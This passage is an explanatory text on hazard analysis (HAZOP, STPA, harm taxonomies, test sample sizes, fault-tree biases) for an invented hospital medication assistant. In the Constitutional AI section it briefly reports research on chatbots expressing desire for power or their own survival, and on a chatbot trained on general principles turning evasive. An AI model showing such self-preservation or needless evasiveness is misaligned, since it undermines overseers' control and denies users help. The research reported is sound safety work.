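It also depends on what "right" means. If "right" means "as the treatment plan specifies", a machine that accurately delivers a mistaken plan meets that standard. The same problem arises if the team checks the hospital assistant's answers only against the prescription record, which may be out of date.

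### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first used for industrial processes, gives analysts a fixed set of guide words to apply to whatever a system is meant to do. According to a University of Idaho guide, the team selects a component, notes its design intention and picks a parameter such as flow. It then combines the parameter with each guide word, so that "more" and "flow" make "high flow", and asks what could cause this, what would follow, and whether the existing protection is adequate. The method also works for procedures, and the international standard, IEC (2016), includes one as a case study.

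The table uses the consultancy Primatech's meanings and adds "early" and "late" from a longer list in Risky Thinking's *Guide Words*. The replies come from the invented assistant when it is meant to tell a patient to take one 500 mg tablet of a painkiller up to four times a day.

| Guide word | Meaning | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intention is achieved, and nothing else happens | Does not reply |
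| More | Quantitative increase | Says to take three tablets at a time |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Says to take half a tablet |
| As well as | The whole intention is achieved, together with something else | Gives the right dose and recommends a second painkiller |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | Says "one tablet" and leaves out how often |
| Reverse | Logical opposite | Tells the patient to stop taking the tablets |
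| Other than | Complete substitution | Gives the dose of a different medicine |
| Early, late | Relative to clock time | Replies after the patient has already guessed |

The guide words cover every possible deviation in a quantity. Any unintended flow is either more or less than the intended one, and "no" and "reverse" are special cases of "less" for zero and backward flow. But a sentence about medicines is not a quantity, and many of the mistakes a language model makes are substitutions, such as a different medicine, a different patient or an invented fact, which all go under "other than".

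"Other than" is therefore a catch-all. Chemical plant teams use it for start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as for the wrong liquid in a pipe. It is still more useful than "other" at the bottom of a hazard list, because the team applies it to one narrow intention at a time. For example, a team can more easily think of what a reply could contain instead of the dose than of what else could go wrong with the assistant.

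The exercise also reveals a flaw in M1. A patient who reads "one tablet" and takes one every hour could be poisoned, even though each 500 mg tablet is within the range for a single dose. The team can fix this by defining "dose" in M1 as the amount, interval and daily maximum, and counting a reply that omits any of these as a breach.

HAZOP assumes that the design intention is right, since every guide word describes a departure from it. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that specified functions are safe and correct. They point out that an analysis of technical failures alone may omit controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Similarly, if a patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription, the assistant could repeat the prescribed dose exactly, with no deviation for a guide word to describe, and still harm the patient. M1 covers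 this case as long as someone has updated the kidney results, because its range depends on the patient's kidneys.

### Checklists

Analysts can also start from an existing list. Leveson and Thomas observe that hazards are often very similar within an industry, so a team can probably reuse a list with small changes. They provide lists for nuclear plants, civil and military aircraft, radiation therapy and cars. A checklist covers every hazard its compilers knew about, which may be a great many in an old industry whose accidents investigators have studied for decades.

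Reusing a hazard list from earlier systems assumes that the new system resembles them. The list for military aircraft begins with three hazards: violating minimum separation, losing control and losing airframe integrity. An aircraft that carries weapons needs four more, including a weapon that fails to launch or explode on command. A team that copied only the first three for an armed aircraft would have a list that looked complete but left out the weapons hazards. Analysts of a new kind of AI system can borrow less, since few accident records exist and most of them are recent.

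For that reason, a checklist is better for reviewing a hazard list than for writing one. The review takes little time and may catch a hazard that the team overlooked because it was too familiar.

### What has to be controlled

The remaining approach is to ask what the system must control to prevent the hazard, and then how that control could go wrong. Festor and colleagues came close to this with the AI Clinician. The program controls two drugs, so they looked for scenarios in which a patient gets too little or too much of either.

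This division is exhaustive if it includes everything the system can do to cause the hazard. Physics limits what a vehicle can do. An aircraft on the ground, for example, can change its motion only by speeding up, slowing down or turning, so analysts who consider all three have covered every way it can move towards an obstacle. There is no such short list for an assistant that writes sentences, so analysts have to decide what counts as a separate action.

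STPA applies the same idea to commands. After agreeing on the hazards, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, including people, software and machinery, and list the commands. Leveson and Thomas then distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

1. The controller does not give it, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives it, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
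4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to commands with a duration, such as pressing a brake.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", and ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also treats them as the only possibilities. The reasoning seems to be that a controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command may start at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. Any other fault, such as too much force or the wrong direction, belongs to the second type.

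Much of this completeness comes from the breadth of the second type, "giving the command leads to a hazard", which would be a catch-all if analysts could stop there. Leveson and Thomas prevent this by requiring a context for every entry. For example, "the automatic brake gives the brake command" needs the addition "during a normal take-off", because braking is often right. They also divide the type into commands that are never safe in a particular context, commands with too much or too little of something, and commands in the wrong direction.

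How useful the four types are depends on how finely the analysts divide the commands. If the hospital's team treats "reply to the patient" as a single command, seven of its eight hazards fall under the second type and only M5 falls under the first, so the classification hardly helps. The team could instead split the reply into smaller actions, including "refer the patient to emergency care". Not referring is then M5. Referring when there is no emergency wastes an ambulance and may teach patients to ignore the advice. Referring too late is a case the team had not considered. For example, the assistant might ask three questions about a patient's chest pain before it mentions an ambulance. The team should add to its requirement that the referral must come in the first reply.

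Safeguards are also controllers, and they can issue unsafe commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to systems that use machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the hospital, a filter for M8 might block a parent who asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a child who has just swallowed some. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types to tools that use language models to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved.

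The proof of completeness covers only the commands in the diagram. If the hospital forgets to include a pharmacist's ability to send her own replies, checking the four types will not reveal the omission. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as the distance between components or how a fire spreads. A correct command can also fail to take effect, as when a patient never opens the message telling her to call an ambulance. STPA deals with such cases in a later step.

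They report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods such as HAZOP found, and many more, often involving software. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Even a favourable comparison shows only that one method missed less than another, because nobody has a full list of hazards to compare them with.

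*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a thorough analysis of a small system with 5 components and 20 commands could identify 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that explain how losses might follow. It says that producing and maintaining all of this would take a small team a great deal of work, and suggests that language models could draft some of it for engineers.

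### Ten sub-hazards and five blanks

Leveson and Thomas divide hazard H-4, in which an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, by what designers need to control to prevent it. They name deceleration, acceleration and steering, and list ten sub-hazards under these headings. The list seems thorough, and it is easier to check as a grid with the controls as rows and the types of error as columns. The column headings here are not theirs, and "too little" includes stopping too soon.

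| | Too little | Too much | Uneven or in the wrong direction | At the wrong time | For too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | On landing, in a rejected take-off or while taxiing (H-4.1) | *Blank* | Turns the aircraft towards other objects (H-4.2) | After V1 in a take-off (H-4.3) | *Blank* |
| Acceleration | During take-off (H-4.6) | While taxiing (H-4.4) | Turns the aircraft towards other objects (H-4.5) | During landing or when parked (H-4.7) | During a rejected take-off (H-4.8) |
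| Steering | Not enough to follow the path (H-4.9) | *Blank* | Takes the aircraft off the path (H-4.10) | *Blank* | *Blank* |

V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping within the runway, so they have to continue the take-off.

Ten of the fifteen cells have an entry. A blank cell may mean that the error is impossible or harmless, that another entry covers it, or that the analysts missed it, and readers cannot tell which from the grid alone.

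The sub-hazards seem to omit excessive deceleration. An aircraft that brakes too hard after landing could stop on the runway with another one coming in behind it. It could also lock its wheels, burst a tyre and slide towards a building, though H-4.2 may cover the slide. Deceleration that lasts too long can leave the aircraft stopped on the runway too. One new sub-hazard would cover both cases: "deceleration stops the aircraft on a runway or taxiway that others are using". Inverting it gives the requirement that the aircraft keep enough speed to clear the runway unless the crew decides to stop.

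Leveson and Thomas do catch these errors later. Their tables of unsafe commands include a crew pressing the brake pedals too hard, automatic brakes applying too much force, and braking that continues until the aircraft stops on the runway. They say an unsafe command with no matching hazard may mean a hazard is missing, so the tables should have revealed the gap. But the hazard numbers in the tables do not seem to match the list of ten. Braking for too long has the tag H4-1, which means insufficient deceleration in the list. A reviewer who checked only that every command had a tag would have found nothing wrong.

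Hard braking can also throw passengers forward when the aircraft is not near another object. That injury does not belong under H-4, however the grid is arranged, and needs a different system-level hazard. The closest in their list for aircraft is "Aircraft environment is harmful to human health", which fails the inversion test until somebody defines "harmful", perhaps as a limit on how sharply the cabin may slow down.

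H-4.10 probably covers two of the steering blanks, because an aircraft that turns too sharply or for too long leaves its path. Steering at the wrong time is less clear. If a pilot turns one junction early, the aircraft may be on a usable taxiway that leads to a runway in use. H-4.10 includes this if "path" means the route that the controllers assigned, but not if it means any marked route. Replacing "path" with "assigned route" would remove the ambiguity.

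The filled cells need checking too, because each entry applies only to certain phases of movement. H-4.1 mentions landing, rejected take-off and taxiing, which leaves out a parked aircraft that rolls down a slope because nobody set the brakes. H-4.7 probably leaves it out too, because it is about acceleration that something provides, which most readers would take to mean the engines. Adding the phase as a third dimension would expose such cases, but with five phases (parked, taxiing, take-off, rejected take-off and landing) the grid would have 75 cells, many of them impossible or trivial.

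Analysts who leave a cell blank in a table of unsafe commands should write down why. Leveson and Thomas put "N/A" in some cells of their tables and leave others empty, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone considered the empty ones. A short reason, such as "covered by H-4.10", lets a reviewer challenge the decision.

A table will miss any hazard that lies outside its rows and columns, however many cells it has. If a baggage truck drives into a parked aircraft, the two are too close, but the aircraft did not accelerate, decelerate or steer. The aircraft's designers can do little about this beyond making the aircraft easy to see. The airport controls the trucks, so the hazard has to go on the airport's list.

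## Deciding how finely to divide hazards

The grid of errors for aircraft on the ground could grow from 15 cells to 75, and an analyst could then divide those by weather, runway length or type of aircraft. The hospital's team could likewise split M1, a dose outside the safe range, into an entry for each medicine and age group. Every split makes a hazard more specific but adds a row that somebody has to design for, test and review, so the team needs a reason to stop splitting.

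### A stopping rule

A workable rule is to split a hazard when the cases it covers need different requirements, safeguards, evidence or severity ratings, and to merge hazards when they don't.

The rest of the safety work uses only these four things from a hazard. The severity rating, for instance, determines how rare the hazard has to be. If two conditions lead to the same answer on all four, listing them separately doesn't change the work. If they differ on even one, a joint entry forces the team to hold both conditions to the stricter standard, which costs more, or to the laxer one, which leaves somebody unprotected.

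Leveson and Thomas derive separate constraints for three sub-hazards of braking on the ground. After a landing or a rejected take-off, the aircraft must slow down within a set time. After V1 during take-off, it must not slow down. Uneven braking must not make the crew lose directional control or take the aircraft off the runway. An engineer could not work from a single requirement about "wrong braking", because the brakes must come on in one case and stay off in another.

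Analysts often can't tell whether two requirements will differ until they have written both. A practical approach is to split the hazard on paper, draft the four answers for each half, and merge the halves again if the answers match.

The rule counts only differences that change what somebody does, so analysts can't go on splitting hazards forever just because no two cases are identical. A child's safe dose differs from an adult's, but the requirement "within the formulary's range for that patient" covers both, and the same program checks both. Children would need their own entry if the hospital required a pharmacist to approve every reply about a child's medicine, because that is a different safeguard.

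The right division therefore depends on the design and may change with it. This makes it difficult to keep a permanent list, or to share one among several organizations. A shared list has to divide hazards finely enough for the organization with the most varied safeguards, so parts of it will be too fine for the others.

### One pair to split and one to merge

M3 in the invented hospital's list covers cases where the assistant wrongly approves a medicine because it overlooks either a condition that rules the medicine out or an interaction with another medicine. These two errors look like a single mistake.

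Their requirements differ, though. For a condition, the assistant must check the medicine against the patient's record. For an interaction, it must also ask the patient, because patients take things the hospital never prescribed, such as a painkiller from a supermarket or a herbal remedy. The evidence differs too. A tester can check for a missed condition with one question, but may have to compare two replies to find a missed interaction, because each reply can be correct on its own. The team should therefore split M3.

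Splitting M3 adds an entry to the list, and every entry uses up part of the team's budget for harmful answers. If each half of M3 gets the full allowance of 1 in 100,000, only 1 in 100,000 remains for "other", which then needs 300,000 clean tests, twice as many as before. The team can avoid this by giving each half 0.5 in 100,000, but only if its evidence supports the tighter limits.

M1 should stay a single entry covering both errors found with the guide words "more" and "less", a dose that is too high and a dose that is too low. A clinician might want two entries, because an overdose poisons the patient and an underdose leaves the illness untreated. But both errors break the same requirement, that the dose must lie within the range, and one program compares the dose with both ends. The same test questions can reveal either error. Severity depends more on the medicine than on the direction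 of the error, since too little insulin can be as dangerous as too much.

Severity does suggest a different split of M1, by medicine. Insulin, blood thinners and a few others should have their own entry, because a small error with them can do serious harm and the hospital would probably want a stricter limit on errors and perhaps a pharmacist's approval.

### What a coarse entry hides

An entry that covers several kinds of case usually gets one average score, which can be high even when performance on one kind is poor. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports how the health company Verily tested its mental health crisis filter on 1,800 messages. The filter's sensitivity, the share of real crises it caught, was 99.0% overall, but 94.7% for neglect and 88.0% for eating disorders.

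The filter missed 15 messages about eating disorders but only 9 crises in total, probably because a crisis counts as missed in the total only if the filter raised no alarm of any kind. If so, at least six of the messages about eating disorders set off an alarm for the wrong category.

The stopping rule helps decide whether this matters. If every alarm goes to the same nurse, a single entry for "crisis" is enough, and the wrong name does no harm. But if messages about eating disorders go to a specialist team, at least six people would have reached the wrong place, which the 99.0% figure does not reflect. The reported results imply only about 125 such messages, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in detecting them runs from 81.1% to 92.6%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Verily also tested its own product on its own dataset.

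The organization MLCommons divides these cases more coarsely. Its benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025), grades chatbots on how well they avoid hazardous replies and puts suicide, self-injury and disordered eating in one category. A chatbot that handled eating disorders badly could still get a good grade for that category if few of the category's test prompts were about them.

### What a long list costs its readers

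Leveson and Thomas limit system-level hazards to about seven to ten because a longer list may contain unnecessary detail, be hard to manage and review, and make it harder to notice what is missing.

Gaps can be harder to find in a longer list, even though it ought to have fewer of them. Someone who reads eight entries can keep them all in mind and ask what else could go wrong. With several hundred, a reviewer who thinks of a new danger first has to check whether it is already there under another wording. A long list also looks like proof of thoroughness. And any two entries could overlap or leave a gap between them, with 28 such pairs in a list of eight entries and 49,141 in a list of 314.

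Leveson and Thomas suggest that analysts start with a short, abstract list of hazards and refine it into sub-hazards later if that helps, mainly on large or complex projects. Reviewers can then check the short list for completeness, while designers work from the sub-hazards. They advise newcomers to begin with a small system that doesn't need sub-hazards. The rule for when to stop dividing hazards applies to the sub-hazards. The limit on the length of the top-level list is there to help the reader, and Leveson and Thomas offer it as a rule of thumb, not a research finding.

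A layered hazard list can still have unnoticed gaps. Moving a hazard down a level hides it from the reviewer, and a broad heading such as "steering" can make a reader assume that the entries below it are complete. The five blanks in the aircraft grid were gaps of this kind.

### What a long list costs to test

Suppose a developer wants to show that each category of harm occurs in at most 1 answer in 10,000. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 clean tests. If each category has its own test set, the cost grows in proportion:

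| Separate categories | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 240,000 |
| 12 | 360,000 |
| 314 | 9.42 million |

These figures give 95% confidence in each bound taken alone. To be 95% confident that all 314 hold at once, the developer would need about 27 million tests.

One sample can often serve every category. Suppose 30,000 questions are drawn at random from real use, and a judge who checks each answer against the whole list finds no harm. This bounds the combined rate of all harms at 1 in 10,000. No category can be more common than the total, so the same bound holds for each one, with no correction for the number of categories. Dividing the list more finely then requires no extra tests, although the judge has more to look for in each answer.

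This works only if the limit is a share of all answers, which is the wrong limit for some hazards. If 1 in 1,000 questions to the hospital's assistant describes an emergency, a random sample of 30,000 questions would contain about 30. Even if the assistant sent all 30 patients to emergency care, the hospital could conclude only that the assistant fails in fewer than about 1 emergency in 10. A failure rate that high would still meet the target of 1 in 10,000 answers, because emergencies are rare.

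Nobody would accept an assistant that ignored 1 heart attack in 10, so M5, the failure to refer an emergency, needs a limit per emergency and its own test set. To show that the assistant fails in at most 1 emergency in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 messages that describe emergencies. Collecting that many would take 30 million random questions, so the team would have to write most of the messages itself, and these may differ from what frightened patients write.

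M8, giving a method of self-harm, also needs its own set because few patients ask for such a method. The other six hazards can share one random sample, as long as questions that could trigger them are common. That makes three sets of 30,000 tests, or 90,000 instead of 240,000.

MLCommons gave each of the 12 categories in *AILuminate* an equal set of 1,000 prompts. If a chatbot passed all 1,000 in a category, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%, and only for prompts like those in the test. Half of the prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks outright for something hazardous, and half as if by someone who knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse. Equal sets work well for comparing chatbots category by category, but they can't show how often an ordinary user would receive a hazardous reply.

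### From a single label to 314 categories

Companies that filter chatbot prompts and replies divide harmful content in very different ways, so their schemes show what happens at each level of detail. The categories are not hazards in the STPA sense, since most name a kind of text, such as hate or fraud. MLCommons states that it did not develop its list for assessing the risk of actual harm.

The coarsest scheme labels content as either safe or unsafe. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aegis2.0* that two widely used training datasets use only these two labels. They argue that a filter in a real product needs categories, because the product usually has to tell users why it blocked a request. Their scheme, from NVIDIA, builds on the one in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024).

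The taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is at the other end, with 314 types of risk. Its compilers extracted the risks by hand from 8 government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from 9 AI companies, according to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on the taxonomy.

| Scheme | Named categories | Content that fits none of them |
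|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | 12 | Annotators pass it |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | 12, plus 9 sparse ones | "Other" or "Needs Caution" |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | 12, plus 9 finer ones | "Other" or "Needs Caution" |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 314, grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 | A risk enters only if a source document mentions it |

The largest scheme is layered in the way that Leveson and Thomas recommend, with four headings at the top that anyone can review. Whether its 314 categories are too many depends on the user. Someone who has to show compliance with each document needs an entry for every clause that creates a separate obligation, while an engineer who builds one filter for several similar types would merge them. However finely it is divided, the scheme has no entry for a danger that none of the 24 documents mentions.

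MLCommons tells *AILuminate* annotators to decide only whether a reply is unacceptable under any category, not which one. The benchmark grades each category using the replies to prompts from that category. If a reply to a question about violent crime is unacceptable because it is hateful, it presumably lowers the grade for violent crime.

MLCommons also puts health, legal, financial and election advice into a single category, "Specialized Advice". This is reasonable under the stopping rule because MLCommons sets essentially one requirement for all four, that a reply giving advice must include a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Annotators are not supposed to judge accuracy, so a reply that gave a fatal dose could pass if it ended with "please check with your pharmacist". The hospital could not use this category in place of M1 to M4, because each of those has its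 own requirement for accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues split categories that other schemes had combined. For example, Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, did not separate sexual content about children from other sexual content, or violence from hate. Ghosh and colleagues concede that broad categories may be easier for a filter to predict, but say that customers need the distinctions.

However, they merged plans to commit a crime with confessions of past crimes, which seems to be a mistake under the stopping rule. A chatbot should refuse to help plan a crime, but refusing to talk to somebody who has just confessed to one may be the wrong response.

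### "Other" and "Needs Caution"

Both versions of the NVIDIA scheme have two labels for content that is hard to place. Annotators choose "Other", the residual category, when they are sure that a text is harmful but find no category for it, and they then write a category in free text. They choose "Needs Caution" when they can't tell whether the text is harmful.

In the 2024 data, Ghosh and colleagues count 132 of 26,133 examples under "Other". That is 0.5% of all examples and about 1% of those with a harm label. "Needs Caution" has 3,461 examples, or 13.2%. Its share is the same in the 2025 version, at 3,840 of 29,048 human-labelled examples.

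The small share in "Other" shows that the named categories cover this dataset well, but they may still miss kinds of harm outside it. The prompts came from an existing collection about harmlessness, so a kind of harm that nobody thought to put in that collection can't appear under "Other".

Ghosh and colleagues were still able to standardize the free text into nine new categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorized advice. This is a good way to find where a list needs more entries, because the new categories come from real cases. But some of the nine are rare. Even if the 132 examples from 2024 were split evenly among them, each would have only about 15, too few to test a filter on.

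The larger problem is "Needs Caution", because a filter has to decide whether to block a message. In 2024 the researchers trained two copies of the same filter, one that treated "Needs Caution" as unsafe and one that treated it as safe. They compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how much unsafe content a filter catches with how many of its alarms are right. The stricter filter scored higher on their own test set (0.85 against 0.76) but lower on one from OpenAI (0.68 against 0.77). A second measure, of how well each filter ranks content from safe to unsafe, was almost the same for both. The choice of how to treat the vague label apparently had little effect on what the filters learnt about content and mainly moved the point at which they blocked it.

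In the 2025 version, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe instead of safe raises the share of unsafe human-labelled examples from 52% to 65%. The researchers kept the label because a gaming company and a bank may reasonably make different choices. But a developer who cites a rate of unsafe output in a safety case has to state which choice they made.

It would help to know whether annotators agree less on vague labels than on specific ones. Agreement between annotators was about 74% in both versions of the dataset, but that figure is an average over all the labels, so it would hide any such difference, just as a coarse hazard hides differences among the cases it covers.

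### General rules and specific rules

Developers also have to choose between broad and narrow wording when they train a model. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow is an early case of training on explicit rules. Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built a separate reward model for Sparrow's rules to score replies during training (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

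A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of wording in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI is a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model, rather than a person, judges which of two replies better fits a written principle. Those judgements are used to train a preference model, whose scores for replies are then used to train the chatbot further.

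The researchers picked five kinds of statement they did not want a chatbot to make, such as expressing a desire for power or for its own survival. They wrote four specific principles against each kind, and nine general principles that were all variations on the idea that a reply should serve the good of humanity. They then trained one preference model with each set of principles, using the same questions and the same pairs of replies for both so that only the principles differed. They tested the models on nine sets of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

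The specific principles did a little better on average, though the general ones came close on some traits. The clear exception was an AI's desire for its own identity. On that trait, with the general principles, the harmless answer was preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. A hospital that trained its assistant to "do what is best for the patient" might see the same pattern, with good results on obvious harms and weak results on indirect ones.

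On ordinary harmful content, such as toxic replies, however, the general principles did better than the specific ones, though neither version's training had targeted such content. The specific rules therefore gave better control over the problems they listed, while the general rule did better on unlisted ones.

A catch-all category that is too vague for an engineer to build anything from can still be useful as a training instruction, because the model has already learned roughly what "good for humanity" means. That isn't evidence that the model is safe. The researchers could see the weakness on identity only because they tested each trait separately, since a single test of "good for humanity" would have hidden it in an average.

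Their results also show that how harmless a chatbot appears can depend on the measure. On one measure, crowdworkers chose between two replies and had instructions to mark down evasive ones. On the other, a model scored how harmful a whole conversation was, and evasive replies did well. A chatbot trained on the general principles alone, without data on helpfulness, became evasive in later training. It was the most harmless of three chatbots on the second measure but fell behind on the first. Neither measure is wrong, but a reader can't tell from the word "harmless" alone which one a developer used.

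When a principle is vague, the model fills in its meaning from its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares shaping AI behaviour with legal interpretation, raises the concern that this data may favour some perspectives over others, which is hard to detect before the system is in use. Kundu and colleagues similarly worry that a short constitution leaves important value questions to an opaque model. Their general principles also worked against the unwanted traits only in their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Models have improved greatly since, so size is probably less of an obstacle now, but the worry about hidden values remains.

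*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions for AI models, notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. A developer who adds a specific rule, such as one about doses, therefore has to test whether the model follows it.

A more recent experiment by Ghosh and colleagues tested the use of "Other" more directly. They trained one filter with their full list of categories and another with only the 12 core categories, relabelling all other harmful content as "Other". Both filters were trained on the same examples, with the same safe and unsafe labels. On four tests of telling safe from unsafe content, the filter with the full list had an average F1 of 0.803, against 0.787 for the filter with the shorter list. Naming the extra categories therefore seemed to help slightly, even when the filter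 only had to classify content as safe or unsafe.

The longer list's advantage came mostly from one of the four tests, and the shorter list did better on another. When the researchers added 5,200 examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, the shorter list scored slightly higher, at 0.813 to 0.808. Longer descriptions of each category brought no consistent gain either, and they lengthened each training pass through the data from 12 minutes to an hour. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned what the category names meant.

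A list doesn't have to be final before training, either. The same researchers gave their filters definitions of four categories that were not in the training scheme, including medical advice, and tested them on artificial prompts. The basic filter reached an F1 of 0.895 on medical advice, and 0.941 after extra training on dialogues about keeping to a topic. On prompts for generating explicit images, it reached only 0.699, or 0.772 with the extra training. If a filter can pick up a new category from a written definition, a team can start with a short list and add entries as needed. The definition still has to fit the system, and the one for medical advice forbids personalized advice, which the hospital built its assistant to give.

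## Estimating how much risk the "other" category holds

Any hazard list will miss some hazards, and the safety argument needs a figure for their risk. In the invented hospital example, the limit for "other" is 2 harmful answers in 100,000, which is only what remains of the total after subtracting the limits for the eight named hazards. Testing that limit would take at least 150,000 answers, none of them harmful. Asking someone experienced how much the list leaves out would take far less work, but people tend to answer this kind of question with a figure that is too low.

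### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their full tree for a car that would not start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused, so that the numbers added up to 100. The researchers warned them that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

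*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same researchers, gives the figures. The full tree was shown to 93 students. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Problems from the missing branches belong under "all other problems", so the share given to that branch should have grown by the share of the missing ones. Students with the full tree gave 7.8% to "other" and 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students who did not see those three branches should have given "other" 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

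The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Who judged, and what the tree left out | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people forgot the missing branches | "Other" as judged | "Other" as it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
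| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The third column of the table is calculated from the published figures by deleting the missing branches from the full-tree estimates and scaling up the rest until they add up to 100%. This reproduces the answers of the students in the first row almost exactly. It predicts 43% for the battery and 32% for the fuel system, and they gave 43% and 31%. They seem to have divided all the delays among the listed causes and hardly thought about the missing ones.

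Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which slightly understates how well the mechanics did. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while the two student groups moved 16% and 28%. Still, experienced mechanics gave "other" only half of what it should have had, and the branches they overlooked included the ignition system, which mechanics with the full tree blamed for a quarter of all failures.

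The experiment shows that similar people gave very different answers to the same question depending on which causes they were shown. It can't show what share of cars fail for unlisted reasons, because the last column comes from other people's estimates, not from repair records. A real hazard list could do better, with smaller omissions, since nobody drawing one up would leave out anything as familiar as a flat battery. It could also do worse, because the mechanics needed only to remember the ignition system, whereas an analyst can't remember a hazard that nobody has thought of.

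The result held in a second study, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failure less likely overall. A reviewer who reads a short hazard list may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as the share that belongs to "other".

The amount of detail within a branch made little difference, since mentioning a branch was enough for people to judge how much trouble it would cause. But dividing one branch into two led people to blame the same set of problems for about 30% more failures.

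### Why the missing causes stay missing

Participants may have given these answers because they reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included everything important, leaving little for "other". If so, the experiment measured trust in diagrams more than judgement.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. They varied the cover story about where the tree came from to test credibility. They had people generate causes as a separate task to test whether the missing causes failed to come to mind, which psychologists call an *availability* effect. They also had people sort causes into branches to test for ambiguity, since someone who files a corroded battery cable under "battery" has less to put under "other".

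Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimate. Availability was the main cause, and ambiguity added to the error where a tree's designers could not make the causes or branches clear. A team that words its named hazards well can therefore reduce only the smaller part of the error.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such judgements. In their theory, people attach a probability to the description of an event, not to the event itself. Each description A has a *support*, written s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

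P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts generally increases its total support. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂). Suppose the hospital's eight named hazards have a total support of 90 and the word "other" has a support of 10, so an analyst puts "other" at 10%. She then replaces "other" with "advice that clashes with an earlier reply, advice that the patient misreads, and anything else", with supports of 8, 6 and 6. Their total is 20, so her estimate rises to 20/110, or 18%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

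A further prediction is that people's probability estimates add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but to more than 100% when there are several and a different person judges each one.

### Doctors and "none of the above"

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested these predictions on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. They gave the doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

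"None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long list. The doctors gave these cases 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. Most of the difference came from gastroenteritis, which got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The doctors did better than the students with the car, but naming three diagnoses they all knew still raised their estimate for these cases by 19 percentage points.

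The researchers then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, leave hospital but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than ten. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Among 149 medical students, the estimates were 78% that he would survive his hospital stay and 21% that he would not. These add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts when there are only two possibilities.

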